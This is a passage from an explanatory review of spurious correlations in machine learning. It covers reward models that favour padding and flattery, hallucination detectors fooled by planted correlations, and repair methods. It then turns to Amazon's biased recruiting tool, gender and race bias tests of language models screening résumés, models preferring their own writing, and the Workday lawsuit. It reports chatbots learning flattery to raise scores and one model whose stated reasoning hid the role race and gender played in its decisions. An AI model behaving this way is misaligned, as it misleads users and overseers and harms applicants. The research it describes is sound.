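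*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats the tendency to reward length, an agreeable tone or flattery as the same reliance on shortcuts found in image classifiers. An image classifier encounters a cow on sand by chance, whereas chatbot training selects for high-scoring answers, so a chatbot learns to pad its answers if padding raises the score.

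Ye and colleagues change the reward model's training in two ways. They require a wider gap in score between two answers that are alike in length and tone, where only other qualities can separate them. They also add a penalty for any correlation between the scores and each listed shortcut. They report that this made reward models more accurate on preference data unlike their training data, and made the chatbots trained with them less dependent on shortcuts. However, someone has to list the shortcuts first, and the penalty applies equally to padding and to the extra length that a thorough answer needs. Ravuru and Srivastava found suspicious correlations in another set of preference data, but they did not test whether any reward model uses them.

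### Confidence when the link breaks

Most of these experiments count wrong answers without recording how confident the model was. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied confidence directly in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and described them in ordinary sentences. With probability ρ, they let a person's surname determine the fact, and otherwise they chose it at random, so a higher ρ meant a stronger planted correlation. They trained small language models on half of these people and kept others for testing.

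If a model names a city as the birthplace of an invented person it has never read about, researchers call the answer a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement with no basis. Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs of doubt in the probabilities the model gives to its words or in its internal activity. Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on real text.

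They also proved a version of this result for kernel regression, an older method that approximates the behaviour of very wide neural networks. Each example has the label +1 or −1. In one region of the data there is a strong pattern, and 99 percent of the labels are +1. In another region, the labels are a coin toss. For a new example in the patterned region, the model's output approaches the average label there:

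0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

In the coin-toss region, the output for a new example approaches zero, so a detector that flags weak outputs can identify guesses. In the patterned region, a detector with any threshold below 0.98 fails to flag the guess. The proof requires some technical assumptions, including smoothness at the edges of the regions.

Such guesses can be well calibrated and still be confidently wrong about the exceptions, as with the cow on sand. At ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname would be right for about nine in ten new people generated by the same rule, but the model's probabilities would not distinguish the wrong guesses from the right ones.

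Wang and colleagues tried refusal training as a remedy. They added questions about unfamiliar people with "I don't know" as the correct answer, and matched the names of familiar and unfamiliar people so that a name alone could not reveal whether someone was familiar. As the planted correlation grew stronger, the models refused fewer of the questions they should have refused and recalled fewer facts about the familiar people. Larger models did no better, though the models tested had only 100 million to one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have. Together with the results of Shaib and colleagues, this gives no sign that size helps up to 13 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows whether it helps in much larger models.

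The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Wang and colleagues gave factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. They measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, and used this as a stand-in for ρ. When the overlap was greater, models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts. With the two smaller models, most methods for detecting false answers did little better than chance on the questions with the most overlap.

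Overlap is a poor measure of whether a link is misleading. Things that often appear together may just be well documented, and a model has good reason to be more confident about a well-documented subject. Overlap would also be high for many correct answers. The rise in confidence is therefore weak evidence of a fault, although the failure of the detectors is harder to dismiss. None of these experiments ran a more direct test, which would be to plant a link in a large model, break it, and compare the model's stated probabilities with its accuracy before and after.

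### What repair achieves

The simplest repair is to balance the groups by drawing training examples equally often from each combination of label and misleading feature. The 56 waterbirds on land then appear as often as the far more numerous landbirds on land. The background no longer predicts the label, but the network trains on the same 56 pictures again and again.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed training for the worst group instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas their method minimises

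the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ,

where each L is the average loss in one group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and adjusts the model in proportion.

At first this barely helped on two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss was close to zero in all the groups and there was almost nothing left to improve. The method worked once a heavy penalty on large weights or an early end to training kept the network from fitting everything. On Waterbirds, the heavy penalty had cut worst-group accuracy to 21.3 percent under ordinary training, but the same penalty gave 84.6 percent under the new objective. When a network cannot fit every example, ordinary training leaves the errors in the rare group because they raise the average loss least there, and the new objective prevents this.

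They then added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by trial. A group a hundred times smaller than another gets a term ten times larger, which makes the network fit small groups more closely. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

For a final comparison, they tuned every method's settings, so the results for standard training differ slightly from the earlier ones. Each cell lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

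| Dataset | Standard training | Balanced groups | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Balancing achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did slightly worse than no repair on the sentence pairs, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Every repair lowered average accuracy; worst-group training on Waterbirds lowered it by 3.5 points. That loss is worth accepting if the model will be used on many images of waterbirds on land, but not if it will only be used on images of birds in their usual places, where the repair makes it less accurate.

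Another method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer, using a small balanced set of examples. This takes little compute. Where it works, the earlier layers must already have contained useful information about the true feature that the last layer was underweighting. Ravuru and Srivastava formed the balanced groups from the text patterns they had verified, so they did not need the hand labelling that the method normally requires. For a model that detects toxic comments, they matched the 70.1 percent worst-group accuracy of the version with hand-labelled groups. On a set of sentence pairs designed to cause errors in models that rely on shared words, accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points.

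Choosing the training examples more carefully is less dependable. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested common methods of selecting a small subset of training data, using ten datasets with known spurious correlations. Some methods favoured difficult examples and so produced subsets in which the correlation was weaker, but models trained on those subsets did not reliably perform better on their worst-performing group.

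### Repair when exceptions are scarce

Most of these repairs rely on a record of which group each example belongs to, and on enough exceptions in the validation set, the examples that developers hold back for choosing a method's settings. Delzer and Bender compared repair methods for image classifiers without these advantages. They used small datasets with extremely strong planted correlations and kept the correlations in the validation data too, as would happen in a hospital with no other data to test on.

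They tested worst-group training and last-layer retraining against three methods based on tools that explain a model's decisions. One finds the direction in the network's internal signals that corresponds to the misleading feature and removes it. Another penalises the model for being sensitive to that direction. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, makes slightly altered pictures that flip the model's decision and adds them to the training data to break the link between the misleading feature and the label.

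The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. This ranking calls for caution, partly because Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced that method. Worst-group training may also have been at a disadvantage. Developers typically use it from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to a model that had already learned the misleading link, to keep the comparison even. They also note that earlier independent comparisons had mixed results, with some finding that ordinary training did as well as the leading repair methods or better.

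The findings about missing group labels matter more for practice than the ranking does. All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation needed these labels, so the researchers ran each one once with the true labels and once with labels from an automatic tool. The tool maps which parts of each picture influenced the decision and clusters similar maps. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare, which is when developers would need it most.

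The shortage of exceptions also made it hard to choose a method's settings reliably. If a validation set contains five waterbirds on land, each picture accounts for 20 percentage points of that group's accuracy, so the settings that score best may do so by chance.

### From planted links to natural ones

Planting a link and then breaking it can show that the link caused the errors, but planted links can be far stronger than natural ones. In Waterbirds, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 361 times as high on water as on land, because backgrounds match birds 19 to 1 (95 to 5) in each class, and 19 times 19 is 361. The link planted in the restaurant reviews had no exceptions. For the natural link between the word "never" and contradiction, the corresponding odds ratio is 2.86.

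Natural links can still do serious harm. The celebrity photographs had no planted link, yet worst-group accuracy there was lower than on Waterbirds.

These results don't show how often ordinary models fail this way, because researchers mostly choose datasets that they already know contain a misleading correlation. To estimate that, they would have to sample models regardless of known flaws and publish the cases where they found nothing.

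## Amazon's recruiting tool: what the reporting establishes

The Amazon case rests on one news story, unlike the laboratory experiments. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 10 October 2018) draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project, who spoke on condition of anonymity. The story contains no code, data or test results.

### What the team built

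Amazon began the work in 2014, shortly before a hiring surge that more than tripled its workforce between June 2015 and the time of the report, to 575,700. At its Edinburgh engineering hub, the company set up a team that grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that could quickly search the web for people worth recruiting. One of Dastin's sources said Amazon wanted a program that would take in 100 résumés and pick five people to hire.

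The tool gave candidates between one and five stars, much as Amazon's customers rate products. The ratings came from 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The team taught every model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Dastin doesn't give the exact share from men, and notes that Amazon did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women.

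By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not treating men and women equally when it rated candidates for software development and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One source said that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of computer code.

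### The edits and the end of the project

Dastin writes that Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards "these particular terms". The phrase follows the passage about "women's" and the two colleges, so it is unclear whether the edits also covered the verbs. The sources said the edits could not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Dastin doesn't report that anyone found the models doing so after the edits, though they could easily have used other proxies for gender.

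The team would have had trouble ruling this out by inspecting the terms. If each of the 500 models had a weight for each of 50,000 terms, there were 25 million weights to check, and many proxies look harmless on their own. Comparing the scores of similarly qualified men and women would have been more practical. Dastin doesn't say whether the team tried it.

The tool also had a more basic fault. It often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the underlying data, and the sources described its results as almost random. They said the tool was still in that state when Amazon shut the project down. Executives had lost hope, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One source said a much reduced version survived for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said Amazon had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try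 automated screening again, with a focus on diversity.

### Whether recruiters used it

According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. In an early version of the story, republished as Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to diversity and equality. Versions from later that day add a statement in which Amazon denied that its recruiters had ever used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Amazon gave no further explanation, and didn't deny that recruiters had seen the recommendations.

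The two accounts are compatible if "evaluate" means a formal assessment of an applicant. A recruiter might have used the tool to find names and then judged those people separately. Even so, a low score could have kept someone from the recruiter's attention. Dastin doesn't say how many recruiters saw the rankings, for how long or for which jobs, so there is no way to tell whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

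Many retellings are more definite than Dastin's report. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes the tool as "rejecting women candidates", but Dastin reports lower scores, not rejections. The title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies that Amazon used the tool regularly for three years, but that is roughly how long development lasted, and Amazon denied that recruiters ever used the tool to evaluate candidates. Privacy International also attributes the project's end entirely to the risk of further discrimination and leaves out the near-random results.

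Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018) that Amazon cancelled the project after a year, when the discrimination became clear. But in Dastin's account, the company noticed the problem after about a year and kept the project going until about the start of 2017.

Business students may encounter an openly fictionalised version of the story in the teaching case *Automated Hiring at Amazon* (Wicks, Budd and colleagues, 2021). In the case, the people hired through the tool perform exceptionally well and almost all of them are men, which gives students a dilemma between good hiring and fair hiring. Dastin's sources describe a tool that was neither fair nor good at selecting candidates.

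### Why a male majority is an incomplete explanation

Dastin attributes the bias to the training data, in which most résumés came from men. Meyer's *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (2018) gave the same explanation in *Fortune* the same day. But Dastin doesn't say what label the models were trained to predict, and at least three designs could have produced the reported faults.

**The models may have predicted past decisions, such as whether Amazon hired or interviewed an applicant.** In that case, as in the invented hiring record, résumés with the word "women's" must have succeeded less often than other résumés. Amazon's recruiters might have been biased, the women might have differed from the men in experience, or the gap might have been due to chance in a small sample. Predicting past decisions would also explain the low weight on common skills. If nearly every applicant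 could write code, that skill would not help a model distinguish the people Amazon hired from those it turned down. The same reasoning applies if the models predicted later job performance, except that the gap would have to be in how men and women were rated after Amazon hired them.

**The models may have scored how closely a candidate resembled people in the past résumés.** Goodman assumes this, and says that the résumés belonged to Amazon's existing engineers. Dastin says only that people had submitted them to Amazon, which would include many unsuccessful applicants. Under this design, as with the invented model built only on past hires, a male majority in the résumés is enough to make the model favor men. Dastin describes the models as "observing patterns" in résumés and doesn't mention outcomes, which is consistent with this design.

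The low weight on common skills is harder to explain this way. If 90 percent of past résumés listed a programming language, a simple resemblance score would be nine times as high for a candidate who listed it as for an otherwise identical one who didn't. But many text-matching programs are designed to give common terms less weight, which would explain the low weight here. "Spurious correlation" would then describe the fault only loosely, since the models would have been penalising unusual résumés without linking any word to an outcome.

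**The models may have compared Amazon's applicants with a wider group of people.** That comparison would suit a team that wanted to search the web for candidates. Suppose that women made up 20 percent of Amazon's applicants and 40 percent of the wider group, and that a quarter of the women in each used the word "women's". The word would then appear on 5 percent of the applicants' résumés and 10 percent of the wider group's. A model trained to recognise Amazon applicants would roughly halve a person's odds of being one if their résumé contained the word, even if Amazon had always treated male and female applicants alike. If the wider group also worked in IT, common technical skills would carry little weight. This design fits the reported facts well, but no source says that the team used such a comparison group.

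Adding women's résumés would have reduced the penalty if the models only measured resemblance to the résumés they were trained on, but not if they predicted the decisions of biased recruiters.

Chance could also have contributed. A term with no real connection to the label has about a one in twenty chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance, so 50,000 such terms would produce about 2,500 false positives in each model. Someone looking through them for unfair penalties would find some. But the reported faults all disadvantage women, which is less likely to happen by chance, unless the sources left out examples that favoured women.

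### What the near-random results imply

The tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which a gender penalty alone can't explain. If that penalty had been the only fault, the tool would have overlooked qualified women but recommended qualified men. Amazon would still have had a poor recruiting tool even if the team had removed every trace of gender from the models, so gender bias may not have been the main reason for the closure.

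The low weight on common skills may explain why the tool recommended unqualified people. A model trained on résumés from people who could nearly all write code has few examples from which to learn that coding ability matters. If the team then used it to rank a wider pool, it might not have ranked people who couldn't code any lower. This gap in the training data would be unrelated to gender. Dastin doesn't make this connection, and it is unclear whether the tool ever ranked people found on the web.

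Another possibility is that the models had too few examples. The team divided its data among 500 jobs and locations, so some models may have had far fewer résumés than terms. These could have learned mostly chance patterns and ranked new candidates almost at random.

The gender penalty could do harm even if the tool's results looked random. Suppose a tool gave candidates random scores from a bell curve, then subtracted 0.3 standard deviations from every woman's score. A shortlist cutoff that admitted 5 percent of men would admit only 2.6 percent of women. But a recruiter would have trouble seeing this in a single list. With 80 men and 20 women in the pool, choosing five people at random produces an all-male shortlist about one time in three. Amazon would have needed to compare scores across many candidates to measure the penalty, and Dastin reports no such measurement.

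The size of the penalty is therefore unknown, and could have been anywhere from a tenth of a star to several stars. The stars are also a poor guide to confidence, because Dastin doesn't say how the models calculated them or whether they corresponded to a probability of success. Five stars for an unqualified person would come closest to a confident error, but the report doesn't give the scores of the people the tool wrongly recommended.

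### Amazon's later hiring systems

Amazon tried again with a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. In November 2022 Recode, a technology news site owned by Vox, described a leaked internal paper about it from October 2021. The system was meant to predict which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs would succeed, and to send them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon’s Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist*, its training data included current employees' performance reviews, their résumés and their assessments from when they applied. Amazon had reportedly used it in hiring for software development, technical programme management and medical representatives at its warehouses.

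A performance review is a closer measure of ability than a hiring decision, though a manager's bias can affect it too. Amazon also has reviews only for people it hired, so they can't show how well rejected applicants would have done. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, an article on the recruiting trade site ERE, describes the system as choosing applicants who resemble high-performing employees. If most of those employees are men, this could bring back the earlier penalty, unless the model also learned how they differ from weaker employees.

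ERE quotes the internal paper as finding that the model had precision comparable to that of the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable. It doesn't count suitable people the tool rejects, so a model could overlook many able women without losing precision. The second finding is more relevant, because adverse impact means that a selection method selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. But the quoted passage gives no selection rates, and Amazon made the assessment itself.

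In an undated public account of its hiring tools, Amazon confirms that machine learning can advance applicants for some roles without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. All other applicants go to the recruiting team. The tool doesn't reject anyone, which limits the harm from a low score, but applicants it advances may still have an advantage if interview places run short. Amazon says it studies each tool's effects on different groups before launch, then monitors whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race. It also says successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the screening tool. It publishes no figures with these claims, so readers can't tell how large the difference is or whether Amazon compared similar jobs.

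A newer account, which looks ahead to 2026, does include a figure. Amazon says its technology now assesses how well candidates fit a role during initial screening, and that those who reach an interview are 24 percent more likely to get a positive result from their first round than candidates screened without it. If 25 in 100 succeeded without the technology, about 31 would succeed with it. That suggests the tool is better than the almost random one of 2015, although Amazon doesn't say whether the two groups applied for similar jobs. Like precision, the figure leaves out everyone who never got an interview. Amazon promises regular fairness testing in this account but doesn't mention gender or race. Outsiders therefore have less information than the earlier account gave them, though the omission isn't evidence that Amazon has stopped checking for differences between groups.

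Amazon now also sells hiring technology to other companies. In April 2026 its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released a preview of Connect Talent, a product for employers that hire in large numbers. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) describes AI agents that interview candidates by voice, give them assessments and score the results. In TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, AWS vice president Pasquale DeMaio said the company had based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems, and called the AI "less judgmental" than people.

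The recruiter makes the final decision. Quartz (2026) reports that recruiters see scores and transcripts without names, résumés or other identifying details. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* adds that they can review interview recordings, and a voice often reveals a person's gender. Even when the recruiter can't see a candidate's name, the scoring model could still respond to the way the candidate speaks, much as the earlier models responded to verbs on a résumé.

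AWS also argues that judging every candidate by the same criteria helps reduce human preconceptions. Consistency can keep a recruiter from being harsher with one applicant than with the next, but a model that subtracts points for the word "women's" on every résumé is also consistent. An employer would need to compare scores between groups of similarly able candidates to find out whether Connect Talent has a similar fault. AWS promises a complete audit trail, which could supply those scores, but its FAQs give no results by gender or race.

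## Tests of résumé-screening systems since Amazon's

Since Dastin's report, researchers have run many tests of how other systems score equally qualified men and women. Most of these systems are large language models, which employers can ask to rate or shortlist applicants. Researchers usually use the name-swap test, in which they submit the same résumé under names that suggest different genders or ethnic groups and compare the results.

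### How a name-swap test works

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively White names got 50 percent more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than applicants with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies the method to language models.

For the gender test, they took about 6,000 US adverts for entry-level jobs. For each one they invented four candidates with a school, a grade average and a work history. They gave every candidate a man's and a woman's name from a list of distinctively Black names, and another man's and woman's name from a list of distinctively White ones, which made 48,048 male-female pairs. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview, and counted the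 pairs in which only one candidate got a yes.

With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the man got a yes in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs is 1.92 percent of the total, so men had an advantage of 1.92 percentage points. If gender made no difference, the 2,577 split decisions should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

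(|1,750 − 827| − 1)² / (1,750 + 827) = 330.

This figure would exceed 3.84 by chance alone only one time in twenty. Because the four candidates for each advert are not independent of one another, Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap 2,000 times on random resamples of whole adverts. Nearly all the results fell between 1.71 and 2.13 points.

Only the name differs within each pair, so a gap this consistent must come from the names. Gender may not be the only cause, because a name can also suggest a person's age, income or nationality. Averaging over many names reduces the effect of these other associations, but it doesn't remove one that a whole list of names shares.

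A test that changes only the names on résumés can miss bias based on other words. Amazon's models could have passed it if they ignored names and reacted only to words such as "women's". Real résumés by men and women differ in their wording. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research in which women more often wrote "cared" or "volunteered" and men more often wrote "repaired" or "competed". A list of 29 gender-indicating words in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) includes "womens", "sorority" and "waitress" but none of these verbs.

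Test materials are often artificial too. Gao and colleagues gave the models each employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but not the job's requirements. The test also can't show whether a model was confident when it rejected someone, because a one-word answer doesn't indicate how close the decision was.

### Which gender the models favoured

An early test by Wilson and Caliskan suggested a bias against women, as in the Amazon story. They used three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They put names on 554 public résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. For each model and occupation, they then tested whether men's and women's names were equally common among the selected résumés.

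Men's names were significantly ahead in 14 of the 27 tests and women's in three. These counts don't show how large the gaps were. The result is hard to reconcile with Wilson and Caliskan's comparisons within each race, where women's names were ahead more often than men's, by seven tests to five among White names and 18 to four among Black names.

Later tests of whether a model would interview or recommend someone have mostly found a preference for women. Gao and colleagues tested 12 other models for gender bias. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found a small preference for women in tests conducted in Japanese. The study used 60 real résumés, which a language model had rewritten in the standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of first names and a single surname. Five models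 scored the candidates from 1 to 10, and women averaged 0.16 points more than men. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant preference.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can look fair in a simple test and fail a more realistic one. They instructed several commercial and open models not to discriminate, using four wordings. With little else in the prompt, the race and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. All of these gaps favoured women over men or Black candidates over White ones, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

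Salary estimates showed the opposite result, favoring men. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

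The men's and women's versions differed in more than the name. The men's had adjectives such as "decisive" and phrases such as "technical lead", while the women's had "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés with four models, giving eight combinations of model and role. The male wording raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations, and the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Part of the gap may not be bias, because a technical lead may well earn more than a people manager regardless of gender.

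### Why the results disagree

Many researchers suspect that language models learn a preference for men from their training text, and that developers then overcorrect it by tuning the models on people's preferences, partly to make them less prejudiced. Gao and colleagues' results fit this account. The only 2023 model they tested favoured men and White candidates, while no later model significantly favoured either. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, as one would expect if the same tuning had shifted both preferences.

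But a trend that starts from a single model is weak evidence, and GPT-3.5 had already been tuned this way. Hoffstedde and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested. The same model has favoured men in some tests and women in others, so its release date can't be the whole explanation. Comparing one model before and after tuning would give much more direct evidence, but Gao and colleagues didn't do this.

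The training text's record of who holds which job also does not fully explain the results from Wilson and Caliskan's models. If the models had learned only that, they should have favored women's names in occupations where women are common. But one of the three tests in which they favored women's names was for engineers, 15 percent of whom were women.

When the researchers tested race using White names about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly matching the US population, White names were ahead in 85 percent of the tests. When they used names of equal frequency, Black names were ahead in 52 percent and White names in 22 percent. The models were responding partly to how common a name was, which is no measure of a person's ability. Which version is fairer depends on the test's purpose, since matching the population imitates the applicants an employer would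 see, while matching frequency comes closer to isolating race.

The wording of the prompt can create or remove a gap, but no one has managed to predict how. Three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when Karvonen and Marks gave them a description of Meta's culture. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, and adding the demand for the top 10 percent of candidates brought them back. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but deleting those phrases left gaps of similar size. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but the preference for women hardly changed.

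The job itself seems to matter less, at least in the Japanese test, where women had an advantage for finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse. The wording of an advert may produce larger differences by race than by gender. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models were assigned job-seeker personas and rated their interest in adverts. Ratings for adverts with subtly exclusionary language were lowest under Black personas, while gender made a difference of at most 0.16 points.

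Keita and colleagues' result may differ because they asked a different question. An employer who asks for a salary estimate is partly asking what people like this candidate earn, and men earn more on average. A model that uses gender to answer could be more accurate about the labour market and still be wrong about what the candidate's work is worth, much as the model in the invented hiring record was right about past decisions but wrong about ability. It could then rank a woman higher for interview and still predict lower pay for her. The experiment can't distinguish such a model from one that rates women's work lower.

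### Reliance on proxies

Hoffstedde and colleagues found that hiding the names removed nearly all of the preference for women. Their design almost guaranteed this result, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Real résumés would still contain many other clues to gender after an employer hid the names.

Karvonen and Marks tested a clue to race by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network to résumés without names. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

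The colleges might also differ in prestige, so the preference may not be about race. To check, the researchers used a separate set of invented examples to find the direction in the models' internal signals that distinguished Black from White candidates. They then moved each résumé's signals to the midpoint between the two groups. This sharply reduced the gap between the colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race. The correction brought gaps below 2.5 points across all the realistic tests, and usually below one. It requires access to a model's internal signals, which employers who rent a commercial model don't have.

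Asking a model for its reasons would not have exposed the problem. In one scenario, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Irrelevant features that have nothing to do with gender or race

A model's decisions can vary with candidates' names even when the average gap between groups is small. In Gao and colleagues' test of race, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for the two candidates in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, about 15 percent. Its overall gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, which implies that roughly 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Some may be noise, since language models can answer the same request differently, but noise is still not a good reason to deny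 an applicant an interview.

Adding a name to a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job a lower score with a name than without, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job a higher score with a name. Both effects occurred with men's and women's names, so a test that compared only men's names with women's would have missed them.

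A larger effect involves who wrote the résumé. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written before language models were in wide use. They had several models write a new summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé, and then asked a model to choose between its own summary and the human one. They measured the preference as

chance of choosing its own summary − chance of choosing the human one.

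After adjustments for length, tone and other signs of quality, this came to 82 points for GPT-4o, which means it chose its own summary about 91 percent of the time. The figure was 79 for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3. The adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. All three models tended to choose their own summaries even where these people preferred the human one.

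In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. The effect may be smaller for whole applications, because in the main comparisons the models were given only the summaries, without the usual work history.

"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name for this, because GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and preferences between models were generally weaker and less consistent than those against human writing. The models may partly be favoring a style that language models share. Either way, the style is evidence of which software an applicant used, but is little evidence of whether they can do the job. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text cut its bias against human-written summaries from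 82 to 61 points. Combining its votes with those of two small models that had little such bias cut it to 30.

This result resembles the cow-on-sand example more closely than most of the gender results do. The model relies on a surface feature that may once have accompanied a well-presented application but becomes less informative as more applicants use the same software. An audit that compares men with women, or one ethnic group with another, would miss the problem unless the groups differed in their use of AI.

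### Jared and lacrosse

There is much less evidence about systems that companies have sold. One story, in circulation since 2018, is about a vendor's résumé-screening model. *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, retells it: the model treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the best signs of good job performance. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, takes this to mean that the model was selecting affluent white people.

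Family money may have influenced both who played lacrosse and who got high performance ratings. The sport has a reputation for wealthy players, and wealth could have helped some employees get into good schools and win their managers' favour. Chance is a simpler explanation for the name. Suppose a vendor trains its model on 100 employees, 20 of them rated as top performers, and 1,000 features each appear on exactly three of their résumés. By chance, about seven of those features would appear only on top performers' résumés. A name shared by three successful people could easily be one of them.

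A gender test might not catch such a model. If Jared were one of 20 men's names in the test, the other 19 would dilute its advantage. Reading the features with the largest weights would work better, and "Jared" is easy to spot. But the story comes without the vendor's name or any data, so nobody can check how much weight the model gave either feature, or whether an applicant lost a job because of it.

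### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over automated screening is against Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He claims that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

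Mobley sued under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability, HR Dive reports. The case relies on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. According to the legal research service Midpage, the plaintiffs allege that the tools reflect employers' biases and flawed training data. A court could find a disparate impact without establishing whether that allegation is true.

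So far the court has ruled on which claims may proceed and who may join them. In May 2025 it preliminarily approved a nationwide group action over age discrimination, which allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join. The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), notes that the court gave more weight at that stage to his account of the software than to Workday's evidence. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up an order of March 2026 as "not much, carry on", although many articles treated it as a major development.

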